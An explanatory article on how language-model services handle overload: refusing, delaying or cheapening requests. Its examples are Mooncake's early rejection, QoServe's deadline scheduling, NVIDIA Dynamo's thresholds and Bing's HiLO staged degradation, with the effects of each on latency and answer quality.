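# Load shedding in LLM serving and its effect on output quality

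## How a language model is served and what happens when demand exceeds capacity

Load shedding is the practice of cutting work when demand on a system exceeds its capacity. Electricity companies do it by disconnecting districts, and web services do it by turning requests away. For services built on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the term in a wider sense also covers answering every request but using less computation for some of them. The provider can shorten the prompt, use a smaller or less precise model, or restrict the model's choice of words. These measures may make the answers worse. The loss of quality and the time saved both depend on which part of the serving process the provider changes.

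### One request from arrival to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the service splits it into tokens and queues the request until a GPU (the type of processor that runs the model) has room for it. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, or in a few large chunks, and produces the first token of the answer. In the second phase, decode, the model generates the remaining tokens one at a time, using the previous token as input at each step. At the end of every step, a final layer called the LM head scores each token in the model's vocabulary, and the service uses those scores to pick the next token.

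To produce each token, the model relates it to all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. Recomputing these lists at each step would waste most of the machine's time, so the server keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. *Taming the Titans* (Zhen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of serving methods, describes the gain as a reduction from quadratic to linear time. However, the cache takes up memory, and its size grows with each token. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) tracks this growth. A request with a prompt of s tokens occupies s tokens' worth of cache when prefill ends, s + j after j tokens of output, and s + o when the last of its o output tokens appears. The request releases all of this space at once, and only after that last token.

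Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on many tokens at once, so computing speed usually limits it. Decode does little arithmetic per step but has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory each time, so memory bandwidth usually limits it. Servers therefore batch requests, so that the GPU can read the weights once and apply them to dozens of requests in the same step, in little more time than it would take to serve one. In continuous batching, the standard method, finished requests leave and new ones join at every step.

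*DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long prompt entering prefill can delay the decode steps of every other request on the same GPU. The other users then see their answers stutter. Splitting the prompt into chunks reduces this effect, and many newer systems run prefill and decode on separate GPUs.

### Latency targets and the slow tail

A user of a chat service notices two delays. Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending the request and seeing the answer begin, including time spent in the queue and in prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the time each later token takes to appear. Providers set a target for each, called a service-level objective (SLO). Su, Lan and colleagues (2025) use a TTFT target of two seconds in *Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping*.

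Whether a service meets a latency target depends on the statistic used. Suppose that 94 out of 100 requests get their first token after half a second and the other six get it after 20 seconds. The average is 1.67 seconds, which meets a two-second target even though six people probably gave up. The P95, the value that 95% of requests are at or below, is 20 seconds. Operators watch P95 or P99 because the average can hide slow requests like these.

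The slowest calls matter even more for agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JS²*, collected 1,000 agent runs averaging 6.49 steps, each a model call. If slow calls occurred at random, a task of that length would have a 28% chance of hitting at least one call from the slowest 5%. For the web-search tasks in the same collection, which averaged nearly 13 steps, the chance would be 48%. In practice slow calls cluster in busy minutes, so fewer tasks hit one than these figures suggest, but the affected tasks hit several.

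### Why latency jumps

One might expect a service at 95% of capacity to be a little slower than a service at 90%. Queues do not behave that way. Take a server that handles one request at a time and needs exactly one second for each, while requests arrive at random moments. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BrownoutServe*, give the standard formula for the average time W from arrival to completion:

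W = λτ² / (2(1 − λτ)) + τ

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second and τ the service time. The first term is the wait and the second is the work itself. With τ at one second, the formula gives these values:

| Arrivals per second | Average time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.5 s |
| 0.80 | 3.0 s |
| 0.90 | 5.5 s |
| 0.95 | 10.5 s |
| 0.99 | 50.5 s |
| 1.05 | no stable value; grows for as long as the load lasts |

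Random arrivals come in clusters, and a server with little idle time has little chance to clear one cluster before the next arrives. When arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. If a server can handle one request per second and receives 1.05, the queue grows by about three requests a minute, so after ten minutes about 30 requests are waiting and a new one waits half a minute. If the load then drops to 0.95 requests per second, the queue shrinks by only three requests a minute, so delays continue for another ten minutes after the overload ends.

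In practice, a GPU serves many requests at once, which makes the onset of overload more abrupt. As long as the KV cache has space, a new request joins the next step. Su and colleagues define the saturation point as the load at which GPU memory no longer suffices to start new requests or continue those in progress. Beyond that point, a new request must wait for another to finish. Yang notes in *MorphServe*, a plain-language account of the same work, that the processor may still have spare computing power at that moment. A server that runs out of cache space partway through an answer may have to move a request to slower memory, or discard its cache and recompute it later, which adds work when the server is already overloaded.

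Nie and colleagues turned this into a formula for capacity. They add up the cache a request occupies over all its steps and call the sum g. A GPU with room for M tokens of cache, whose steps take b seconds, can then complete at most

μ = M / (b × average g)

requests per second. Their test machine was a single Nvidia A100 running Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with room for 131,000 tokens and steps of 0.0372 seconds. Prompts and answers each ran to anything between 10 and 1,600 tokens, so that the average g comes to about 1.08 million. The formula predicts 3.26 requests per second, and the GPU managed 3.39. At one and at three arrivals per second the queue usually stayed at five requests or fewer. At five per second it grew in a roughly straight line.

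The same experiment shows why the number of requests is a poor measure of load. The same GPU's capacity fell to 0.61 requests per second when the workload switched to questions about long documents. A service can therefore saturate without gaining users if its existing users start pasting in longer texts.

TTFT and TPOT don't always worsen together. In simulations based on Azure traffic, *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) found that prefill reached capacity at eight requests per second, beyond which TTFT rose drastically. TPOT held steady because the separate decode machines still had room. Users of such a service would wait a long time for an answer to start, then receive it at normal speed.

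### Bursts in real traffic

How often a service reaches saturation depends on how uneven its traffic is. Public traffic records, called traces, give an idea of this unevenness, and Microsoft has released several from language model services on Azure, its cloud platform. In a 57-minute stretch that Wen and colleagues analysed, requests averaged 152 a minute and peaked at 632. A provider with twice the capacity needed for the average would end that peak minute with 328 requests in the queue, and the last person to arrive would wait about 65 seconds. Basit and colleagues examined seven days of Azure traffic in windows ranging from 10,000 seconds down to a tenth of a second, and found that relative variance was highest in the shortest windows.

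*BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the other widely used trace, records 10.31 million requests over 213 days at one regional provider of OpenAI's models on Azure, with more than 3,000 users. Chat traffic followed the working week. Requests through the programming interface (API) came in dense, irregular bursts, probably because software was sending many of them. More than 5% of conversational ChatGPT requests failed, a far higher rate than in ordinary cloud services.

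The same team tested whether burstiness itself does harm by sending two streams of requests to one GPU at the same average rate, 0.326 per second. One stream followed the timing of BurstGPT and the other the smoother timing of ordinary cloud functions. The BurstGPT stream had the higher average latency. When *Shift Parallelism* (2025) replayed 15 minutes of Azure coding traffic on eight high-end GPUs, TTFT and TPOT both rose during each of the three large bursts.

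A trace from Qwen-Bailian, which Wen and colleagues compare with the Azure one, averages 359 requests a minute and peaks at only 488, so its difficulty is sustained load rather than sudden peaks. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace of models with customers around the world. The busiest 5% of seconds in an hour carried at least about 9.5% of the requests, and at times up to 15–18% for small models. *TraceLab* (2026) notes that the public traces consist mostly of chat, API calls and code completion. They miss coding agents, whose prompts grow long and whose calls follow one another automatically. Since agents now make up a large share of the work, the older traces are an unreliable guide to today's peaks.

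Adding servers takes too long to help with a short burst of demand, because each new server has to start and then load tens of gigabytes of weights. Hu and colleagues estimate that this takes more than one to two minutes. Basit and colleagues estimate several minutes, including the time for requests in progress to finish. Keeping enough GPUs for the busiest minute avoids the delay but leaves expensive hardware idle for most of the day.

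### Refuse, delay, or answer more cheaply

A provider that cannot add capacity in time has three options. The first is to refuse some requests with an error message or a usage limit. This protects users already in the system and is at least transparent, since refused users know what happened.

An overloaded server can make requests wait and choose which ones wait. Suppose one request needs 10 seconds and another needs 2. If the server runs the long request first, it finishes after 10 seconds and the short one after 12. If the server runs the short request first, it finishes after 2 seconds and the long one after 12. The average completion time falls from 11 seconds to 7, and only the long request is delayed, by 2 seconds. Reordering doesn't reduce the total work, though, so the queue still grows if arrivals stay above capacity.

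Or it can do less work per request, which moves the saturation point itself. Here the methods differ in what they save.

Prompt pruning removes tokens, old messages or whole documents from the input before the model reads it. This reduces computation during prefill, where the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length. It also saves the cache memory that the removed tokens would have occupied until the answer ended. According to *AGFT* (2025), average prompts in Azure's traffic ranged from 1,200 to 2,100 tokens during a week of May 2024, while answers averaged 100 to 200. For a request with 1,600 prompt tokens and 150 answer tokens, the formula of Nie and colleagues implies that halving the prompt cuts total cache use by 48%. However, pruning may remove information that the answer depends on.

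Quantisation stores the model's weights in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. A common method divides the weights into small groups, keeps one scale factor per group, and rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Each rounding error is tiny, but billions of them carry through the layers and shift the final scores, sometimes by enough to change which token scores highest.

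In exchange, quantisation shrinks the weights by up to three quarters, which frees memory for the cache. On the A100 set-up that Wen and colleagues measured, a model with 14 billion parameters takes about 30 GiB and leaves space for roughly 156 requests of average prompt length. Shrinking all its weights to a quarter of their size would raise that to about 250. On a pair of RTX 4090s, which are cheaper and have much less memory, the number would rise from 38 to about 135. Quantisation also reduces the amount of data the GPU has to read. A GPU that reads two terabytes a second needs about 16 milliseconds to read 30 GiB of weights, and would need a quarter of that after quantisation, although it would still have to read the cache as before. Using a smaller model also saves memory and bandwidth, as well as arithmetic, but a smaller model has different abilities.

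Reducing the vocabulary saves work only in the LM head. In Llama 3 8B, the LM head holds 4,096 weights for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 525 million weights, which is a fifteenth of the model. Scoring only a quarter of the vocabulary would therefore reduce the weights the GPU reads per step by about 5%. It would not reduce prefill work or the size of the KV cache, which are the usual causes of a long queue. The model also could never produce a token outside the reduced list, however well it fit. The method makes most sense for models that are small relative to their vocabulary, because the LM head is a larger share of their weights.

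### Brownout, and when the saving switches on

The idea of doing less work per request under heavy load predates language models. *Brownout* (Klein, Maggio and colleagues, 2014) takes its name from electricity grids, where operators lower the voltage, dimming the lights, to prevent a blackout. Its example is an online shop whose product pages carry recommendations. A setting called the dimmer determines the probability that a page includes them, and a controller lowers it when response times rise. With recommendations off, the shop could take 20 times as many users before saturating. With the controller, it could take ten times as many and still show recommendations to some of them. A product page is still correct without recommendations, but a language model's answer has no optional part that can be removed so easily, so Hu and colleagues, who applied brownout to language models, have to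 accept some loss of accuracy.

The dimmer is an example of load-triggered degradation, in which the system switches to a way of answering that uses less compute when load rises and switches back when it falls. MorphServe (Su et al.) does this with quantised layers. Static degradation stays on regardless of load. A provider that deploys only a quantised model gains capacity at the peak, but its users also get lower-quality answers when load is low and the full model would have fitted easily.

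Load-triggered degradation should make answers worse at busy hours and better again afterwards, while a static change produces a single shift on the day of deployment. However, a daily rhythm in the outputs does not necessarily mean that the provider is using a cheaper model at busy hours. Some servers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large target model checks them, and switch it off under heavy load because it no longer speeds up generation. Wen and colleagues found that the same prompt can produce slightly different text with and without speculative decoding, even with all randomness turned off, because the GPU runs different routines. These differences usually leave the meaning unchanged.

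A technique's existence in the literature does not show that a given provider uses it at peak demand. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) is evidence of real use because in it Microsoft engineers describe a system that their company runs in its search engine, Bing. The MorphServe experiments replayed scaled-down Azure and BurstGPT traffic on test machines, so they show that the method can work but not that any provider has adopted it. Showing that a particular assistant runs at lower numerical precision in the afternoon requires either disclosure by the provider or measurements of that assistant.

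## Refusing or delaying requests: Mooncake and QoServe

A provider that refuses or delays some requests can keep running the same model on the same prompts for everyone else. Some users get an error and others wait, but nobody gets a worse answer. Lowering quality to produce answers that take less compute is worthwhile only if it works better than refusing and delaying requests, so it matters how much a provider can achieve with those two methods alone.

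### Refusing before the work begins

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, runs its chatbot Kimi on a serving system called Mooncake. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that was often overloaded at peak times because requests grew much faster than the company's supply of GPUs. Adding machines at short notice was usually impossible, so the engineers had to decide which requests to refuse and when.

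Mooncake runs prefill and decode on separate machines, and a scheduler called Conductor picks one of each for every request. After prefill, the decode machine checks its load again, since other requests may have filled it. If it can no longer meet the TPOT target, it rejects the request and the prefill work is wasted. Prefill is a lot of work for Kimi, whose prompts averaged 8,590 tokens and answers only 182 in a one-hour sample of 23,608 requests. The user also has to wait for prefill to finish before receiving an error.

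Early rejection moves the decode check to when the request arrives. Conductor predicts the TTFT on the prefill side and the TPOT on the decode side, and divides each by its target to measure load. If either load is over the limit, Conductor refuses the request with HTTP error 429, "Too Many Requests".

### Why early rejection made the load swing

The method unexpectedly made prefill load and decode load swing in opposite directions during 20 minutes of observation on a cluster of 20 machines. Conductor checked the decode load when a request arrived, but the request reached the decode machines only after prefill. When both loads were low, Conductor admitted many requests, and the decode load stayed low while those requests were in prefill. Once they moved to decode, the decode machines filled up and Conductor refused new requests, which left the prefill machines idle. When the decode machines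 emptied, Conductor again admitted many requests. The swings were worse in clusters with few prefill machines and where prefill took longer.

The engineers solved this by predicting the decode load at the time when a new request would finish prefill. Predicting the length of each answer would be most precise, but it either takes a lot of computation or is inaccurate. Mooncake instead uses the same fixed decode time for every request. Suppose that this time is 20 seconds, that prefill takes 10, and that the decode machines can serve 50 requests on time. They now hold 40, of which 15 have been decoding long enough to finish within the next 10 seconds. Another 30 requests are in prefill. The forecast is 40 − 15 + 30 = 55, which exceeds the limit of 50, so Conductor should refuse the new request even though the decode machines have room now.

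Qin and colleagues tested the policies on eight prefill and eight decode machines, replaying the timings and lengths of 23,000 real requests at double speed.

| Policy | Requests refused | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks before prefill and before decode | 4,183 | 18.2% |
| Early rejection | 3,771 | 16.4% |
| Early rejection with predicted decode load | 3,589 | 15.6% |

The best policy answered 594 more requests than the original one, a gain of about 3%. The gain is useful because it requires no extra hardware, but the policy still refused nearly one request in six, since better timing of refusals cannot make up for a large shortage of capacity.

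A later journal version, *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports much larger gains for the whole system. By then the system was processing over 100 billion tokens a day. Compared with Moonshot's previous systems, it let Kimi handle 115% more requests on one type of GPU and 107% more on another. Most of this gain probably has little to do with rejection. Mooncake also stores KV caches and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. This saves prefill work without changing the answer, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

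The saving shrank as traffic grew. The share of cache that Mooncake could reuse had peaked at 50%, but it fell below 20% at busy hours because the memory filled up and the system deleted entries too early. Moonshot then added slower storage and stopped caching text that was unlikely to recur, such as web search results.

### Postponing some requests so that others arrive on time

A person in a chat wants a reply within seconds, but a company that has its emails analysed overnight doesn't mind a half-hour delay. Providers often keep separate GPUs for urgent and non-urgent work, so one group can be overloaded while the other is mostly idle. *QoServe* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of work on the same GPUs. The team, from Microsoft Research India, described an earlier version of the system in *NIYAMA* (2025).

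QoServe gives each request a deadline according to its latency class. The tests used three classes: chat, with a first token within six seconds and 50 milliseconds for each later token; summaries that must be complete within ten minutes; and batch jobs that must be complete within 30. For chat, the deadline of the nth token is

arrival time + TTFT target + (n − 1) × TPOT target

so the 101st token is due 11 seconds after the request arrives. If the answer starts after two seconds and keeps to the target pace, every token comes four seconds early. QoServe can spend this slack on other people's prompts.

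QoServe varies the size of the prefill chunks. With chunks of 256 tokens, decode steps stay within 50 milliseconds. Chunks of 2,500 tokens double the throughput but delay every answer in progress on the same GPU. Before each step, QoServe predicts how long chunks of different sizes would take and picks the largest that the slack before the deadlines allows. This raised throughput by 20%. The reader may see the text slow down for a moment, even though no deadline has passed. The model still processes the full prompt with its full weights, so the answer is the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

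QoServe also has to choose whose prompt to process next. Taking the earliest deadline first works well until load slightly exceeds capacity, and then almost every request is late, because the server keeps working on requests that are already overdue. Taking the shortest prompt first keeps most waits short but neglects long prompts, even when load is low. QoServe combines the two rules. It adds a penalty for each prompt token still to process and serves the request with the lowest total:

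arrival time + TTFT target + α × remaining prompt tokens

In the tests at constant load, α was 8 milliseconds per token. If a 500-token chat request and a 10,000-token one arrive together, their totals are 10 and 86 seconds, so other 500-token requests can arrive up to 76 seconds later and still go ahead of the long one. When load varies, QoServe lowers α to 1 millisecond per token in quiet periods, which cuts the 76 seconds to 9.5.

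Under heavy load, some requests will be late whatever order they are served in. QoServe handles this with eager relegation. Just before processing a prompt, it checks whether the request has missed its deadline or is about to, and if so, moves it to a separate queue until load falls. Delaying a request that is certain to be late adds no missed deadlines, while serving it immediately could make several others late, but people who have already waited must wait longer. An operator can also mark some requests as less important, such as those from free accounts, and QoServe postpones these first. It never interrupts an answer that has begun.

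Goel and colleagues first measured how many GPUs this saves. Separate clusters needed 13 A100s to serve 35 requests per second of Azure coding traffic with Llama 3 8B. QoServe needed 10 and missed no deadlines. When the separate clusters had only 10 GPUs, 60.4% of requests were late.

In the overload test, load alternated between two and five requests per second every 15 minutes for four hours, and the team marked a random fifth of the requests as unimportant. Serving requests in order of arrival made 81.88% of them late, and serving the earliest deadline first made 84.12% late. With QoServe, 8.64% were late, and every important request was on time.

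The unimportant requests paid for this. Since all the late requests came from that fifth, about 43% of the fifth were late. Among chat requests 16.03% were late overall, which means that about 80% of the unimportant ones were. The longest wait for a postponed request was about 3,900 seconds, or 65 minutes. QoServe refuses nobody, but a person who gets a chat reply after an hour has in effect been refused. (The other schedulers did even worse here, with waits of up to 93 minutes.)

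The gap between 8.64% and more than 80% also owes something to QoServe's higher throughput. The average load in that test was about 3.5 requests per second. In a separate test of QoServe's components, the earliest-deadline scheduler could handle only 2.75 per second, while the full system could handle 3.65. If those capacities carry over, the older scheduler was bound to fall further behind with every cycle. The component test shows what each technique contributes:

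| Scheduler | Requests per second on time | Late at 6 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first | 2.75 | 100% |
| With flexible chunks | 3.30 | 74% |
| With eager relegation as well | 3.60 | 26% |
| With the penalty for long prompts as well | 3.65 | 16% |

Relegation hardly raises capacity, but in a severe overload it prevents more late answers than either of the other techniques.

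Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Greedy Chunking* that QoServe may use up all its slack in one step and have room for only a small, inefficient chunk in the next. Their system, SlidingServe, plans two steps at a time. It can also leave some prompts out of a batch so that a more urgent one gets its first token in time. In their tests, SlidingServe served 9.7% to 30% more requests per second than QoServe while meeting the latency targets. When load alternated between 1 and 2.5 requests per second, its rate of missed targets was 23.74% lower. These tests used small models on consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards, so the gain on a large cluster could differ. SlidingServe's slowest requests sometimes waited longer because, like QoServe, it sends late requests to the back of the queue.

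### Thresholds, limits and prices

Dynamo, an open-source system from the chip maker NVIDIA that distributes requests among many machines, called workers, can also reject requests. According to NVIDIA's *Request Rejection (Load Shedding)*, the manual for an early version, a worker counts as busy when its KV cache is too full or it has too many prompt tokens in prefill. The manual's example sets these thresholds at 85% of the cache and 10,000 tokens. The manual suggests 70% and 5,000 for operators who want low latency, and 95% and 20,000 for high throughput. If all workers are busy, Dynamo refuses the request with error 503, "Service Unavailable", and a message to retry later.

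Newer versions of Dynamo return error 529 for overload and keep 503 for a service that is down, as NVIDIA's *Request Rejection* explains. Rejection is off by default, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026), so a company that runs Dynamo doesn't necessarily reject requests. The formulas in NVIDIA's *Request Rejection Architecture* use the current load, as Mooncake's first version of early rejection did, so a Dynamo cluster with separate prefill and decode machines could develop similar swings in load.

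Providers can also reduce or move demand before their servers overload. Usage limits cap what each customer may send, but limiting the number of requests is crude because long prompts use far more capacity than short ones. Prices can move work to quieter hours. In 2024, OpenAI offered developers a 50% discount for waiting up to 24 hours for their answers, as Qin and colleagues note. Providers can also give customers different priorities. Since July 2026, NVIDIA's Dynamo has let a client program state a request's priority in the request header, which a provider could use to put paying customers first.

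### Errors and waits

A developer can count refusals by their error codes, and anyone can time a slow answer. Automatic retries make the two harder to tell apart. NVIDIA's sample client program makes up to five attempts, waiting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after successive refusals. It adds a random fraction of a second to each wait so that refused clients don't all retry at once. If every attempt fails, the user waits at least 31 seconds before seeing an error. If the fourth succeeds, the user sees only a slow answer and can't tell whether the request was refused or held in a long queue.

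Answering with a smaller model instead of refusing requests would distribute the harm differently. In the Mooncake test, the best policy answered 19,411 requests at full quality and left 3,589 unanswered. If a provider could serve all 23,000 by using a smaller model for some of them, those 3,589 would get answers instead of errors. But if it had to use the smaller model for all of them, the other 19,411 would get worse answers. The users who sent them would have no error code or delay to alert them, and could notice the change only from the text itself.

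## Planned degradation in production: Microsoft's HiLO at Bing

For years, Microsoft has lowered the quality of Bing's answers when load is heavy. Each of Bing's many services monitored its own load and, past a threshold, switched off features, did less processing or reused stored results for longer. This kept Bing available more than 99.95% of the time, but nobody could predict how good its results would be when several services cut back at once. HiLO (High Load Optimizer), which Bing has used since 2025, coordinates the cuts so that engineers can test them beforehand.

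### A ten-minute spike and a four-hour recovery

Risvik and colleagues at Microsoft explain the need for HiLO with one incident. A new feature had increased the number of calls to a model-serving service that several parts of Bing shared. The feature had passed tests on only a fraction of the traffic. After the full release, one data centre was close to its limit, and a traffic spike of less than ten minutes pushed it over. The shared service cut its own work and stayed up. The programs that depended on it had no coordinated way to reduce their calls, so they continued as before and accumulated delays and errors.

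Relevance fell by 1.11 points on the OneDCG measure. Stability, a measure of consistency, fell from about 90% to about 63% and took over four hours to recover. For another two days, relevance dipped whenever load rose, until engineers reduced the extra calls.

OneDCG is a variant of discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard score for a ranked list. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the usual formula, in which every result has a relevance grade and results lower down the page count for less:

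DCG = sum over all results of (2^grade − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

The first result has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. The common version, NDCG, divides the weighted sum by the best score possible for that query, so results can get the maximum score even when only mediocre pages are available. Microsoft hasn't published its formula for OneDCG, but *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) defines a metric of the same name that divides by a constant, the score of a list in which every result is perfect. This kind of score falls whenever the results get worse, regardless of which pages were available.

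If Bing's version works the same way, with ten results and a scale of 0 to 100, replacing a perfect first result with a worthless one lowers that query's score by 22 points. An average drop of 1.11 points would then equal one search in 20 losing its perfect first result. The actual damage was probably spread over more searches in smaller amounts.

To measure stability, Bing compares pairs of identical queries from the same time window and counts how many pairs got identical responses. On a normal day stability is 90%, meaning one pair in ten differs, while at 63% more than one in three does. Bing's engineers use stability mainly as a sign of trouble in the underlying services, because a search engine could score 100% by always returning the same bad page.

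### From load to a product state

Each service participating in HiLO reports a load factor, a number that rises as the service nears overload. Each team chooses the signal that fits its service's bottleneck, such as processor use for ranking, GPU use for models, or queue length for a service that depends on the network. Every two minutes, HiLO combines these numbers and selects one of six product states, from L0 (full quality) to L5 (the deepest cuts). It does this separately for each data centre and each type of search, so image search can be in a different state from web search.

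A product state sets the service level of every participating service. In a sample configuration, moving from L3 to L4 lowers one service by a level and leaves another unchanged. HiLO allows only six combinations of service levels. Each type of search, such as web search, typically involves about a dozen major services and models. If twelve of them had three levels each, set independently, there would be 531,441 possible combinations, and an overload could put Bing in one that nobody had tried.

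Preparing the degraded product states takes weeks to months. The owners of each service first estimate what a cut would save and how much it would lower quality, and check the estimates by experiment. They and the teams whose programs call the service then agree on how to reduce those calls. Finally, engineers try out whole product states on test traffic and then on real users, typically 0.5% of them for one or three days, then 1% and 5%. One service had more than 90,000 small sub-workflows, and finding out which ones Bing could do without took three months of analysis.

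HiLO moves step by step to deeper states as load rises. When load falls, a damping setting slows the return to L0, because a system that recovers too quickly may immediately overload again. Operators choose the damping strength. Strong damping gives consistent results but keeps users on the degraded version longer.

HiLO makes a decision every two minutes, which is faster than a human operator but allows only four or five decisions during a nine-minute spike. Each service therefore keeps its own protections and applies either its own level or HiLO's, whichever is stricter. If HiLO fails, searches still go through because requests never pass through it. Bing also tries to send excess traffic to other data centres before it lowers quality in any of them.

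### What Bing cuts

Risvik and colleagues list five ways to take load off an expensive model:

| Action | What changes | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer multi-queries | One search leads to fewer queries (probably variants of what the user typed) | Mild to moderate |
| Fewer documents | The model evaluates fewer pages | Mild to moderate |
| Longer cache expiration | Bing reuses stored results for longer | Mild to high |
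| Layer reduction | The model runs with some of its layers removed | Moderate to high |
| Skipping the model | Bing ranks the pages without it | High |

Layer reduction is the only action on the list that makes the model itself weaker. Microsoft had validated it but not yet deployed it when Risvik and colleagues published their account. Their figures for one ranking model, which puts pages in order of relevance, include it at the two deepest states:

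| State | Calls to the model | Latency per call with fewer layers | Loss in OneDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −3% | no change | under 0.1 |
| L2 | −7% | no change | under 0.1 |
| L3 | −13% | no change | under 0.1 |
| L4 | −22% | −7% | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| L5 | −29% | −12% | 0.1 to 0.25 |

With 29% fewer calls per search, the model can handle about 1.4 times as many searches. If the time per call is a fair measure of the compute it uses, layer reduction would raise the total saving at L5 from 29% to about 38%. The gradual cuts reduce quality much less than throttling the model or skipping it altogether, either of which lowers quality by far more than 0.5 points.

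Other services save more. The reranking service uses 5% less processor time at L1, 23% less at L3 and 36% less at L5. The execution engine has only one degraded level, which starts at L3 and saves 40%. The loss from each of these measures is at most 0.25 points, but a deep product state applies many of them together and the losses can add up.

Bing could instead have used per-request routing, in which a classifier sends each query to a high-compute or a low-compute model. The engineers rejected this because a classifier sometimes sends a hard query to the low-compute model even when the servers have spare capacity. With HiLO, every search gets the high-compute model under normal load, but during an overload HiLO makes the same cuts to hard and easy queries. It can delay the cuts for high-priority requests, but priority depends on the value of the request, and a valuable request may be an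 easy one.

### Nine surges in January

In January 2026, traffic rose above the overload threshold nine times across Bing's data centres. The surges peaked at 1.02 to 2.38 times the normal peak and lasted from about ten minutes to about three hours. The largest drop in OneDCG was 0.425 points, within Microsoft's limit of 0.5, and it occurred during the surge that reached 2.38 times the normal peak. Availability stayed above 99.95%, and the share of searches without results remained normal.

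Bing was degraded for only part of each surge, because spare capacity absorbed some of the extra traffic. Nine three-hour surges would total 27 hours, which is under 4% of the month even if they had all hit the same data centre. An ordinary user would rarely have seen a degraded page because of a traffic surge.

It is harder to tell how much HiLO itself contributed. In one later overload, a model ran short of capacity for about six hours a day on two days, and OneDCG fell by only 0.14 points. Risvik and colleagues compare this with the 1.11-point fall in the original incident, but the two overloads differed in more than the presence of HiLO, and the later one came at 0.94 times peak traffic. The engineers also ran a more controlled comparison, slowly raising artificial traffic to about twice the normal peak in two data centres, with and without HiLO. OneDCG did not fall with HiLO, but it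 fell by only a few hundredths of a point without it. HiLO had a clearer benefit for failed searches, which were more frequent without it and rose sharply towards the end of the test in one data centre. The engineers consider the real surges more representative, because load in the tests rose gradually and for a short time.

HiLO faced a longer test when Microsoft took a large US data centre offline for maintenance for more than 30 hours and two others took over its traffic. One of those two spent 16.7 hours in degraded states, 83% of that time in the mild L1 and L2 states. The other didn't have enough capacity for one GPU-based model. HiLO cut back, load fell, HiLO restored full quality, and the overload returned. This cycle repeated for hours, until engineers gave the model more capacity. The largest loss in OneDCG was 0.38 points, but two people who typed the same query a few minutes apart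 could get different results. Stronger damping would have prevented the swings, but Microsoft accepted them because staying in a degraded state for too long would have cost more revenue.

All these figures come from the company that runs the system, and its engineers chose which ones to publish.

### What users did differently

Before adopting a product state, Bing runs an A/B test that gives a random group of users the degraded version and the others the normal one. Risvik and colleagues published results for the two mildest states. Values are relative to full quality, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

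| Measure | Device | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | Both | about 0% | about 0% |
| Fresh content | Desktop | −11.02%* | −15.21%* |
| Fresh content | Mobile | −10.70%* | −14.41%* |
| Reformulated queries | Desktop | +0.14% | +0.36% |
| Reformulated queries | Mobile | +3.49%* | +1.93% |
| P95 latency | Desktop | −1.65%* | −3.30%* |
| P95 latency | Mobile | −1.69%* | −3.37%* |

The gain in speed is too small for anyone to notice. If the slowest 5% of searches took at least a second, L2 would lower that threshold by about 33 milliseconds. The test also can't show the main benefit of degradation, keeping queues short during an overload, because the load on the servers hardly changes when 5% of users or fewer are in the degraded group.

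The largest change is in freshness, apparently the rate at which Bing shows very recent content. At L1, calls to the ranking model fall by only 3% and OneDCG by less than 0.1 points, but freshness drops by 11%. Longer caching would have this effect, though the engineers don't name the cause. Somebody looking for the score of a match in progress would get an older page, and a company that watched only its relevance score wouldn't notice the drop in freshness. The engineers warn that freshness and engagement can worsen further in the deeper states while OneDCG stays steady.

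A reformulated query is one that the user rewords and sends again, usually because the first results were poor. The 3.49% is a relative increase. If 200 of every 1,000 mobile searches normally led to a reformulation, about 207 would do so at L1. Oddly, the increase was smaller at L2, where the cuts are deeper. If there were no real effect, four independent comparisons would still have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the mobile result could be due to chance. The engineers point out that all four values are positive and interpret this as a mild but measurable loss of quality. That seems more likely than chance, given the loss of freshness, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

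Reformulation is probably the best sign in the table that users were dissatisfied. *What Matters in a Measure?* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) describes research that combined search records with facial-expression recognition software. Queries that people went on to reword were associated with expressions of anger.

The flat number of daily users is much weaker evidence. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) write in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that the design of an A/B test largely fixes the number of users in each group. They recommend measuring how often each person comes back, in sessions per user, but the published HiLO results don't include this metric. Few people change search engines after one to three days of slightly worse results, and even sessions per user hardly changes in most Bing experiments, as Kohavi noted in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*.

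Other business measures can improve when search gets worse. A bug in an earlier Bing experiment gave users very poor results, and Kohavi and colleagues found that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. A provider that judged a degraded state by short-term revenue could therefore mistake worse results for an improvement.

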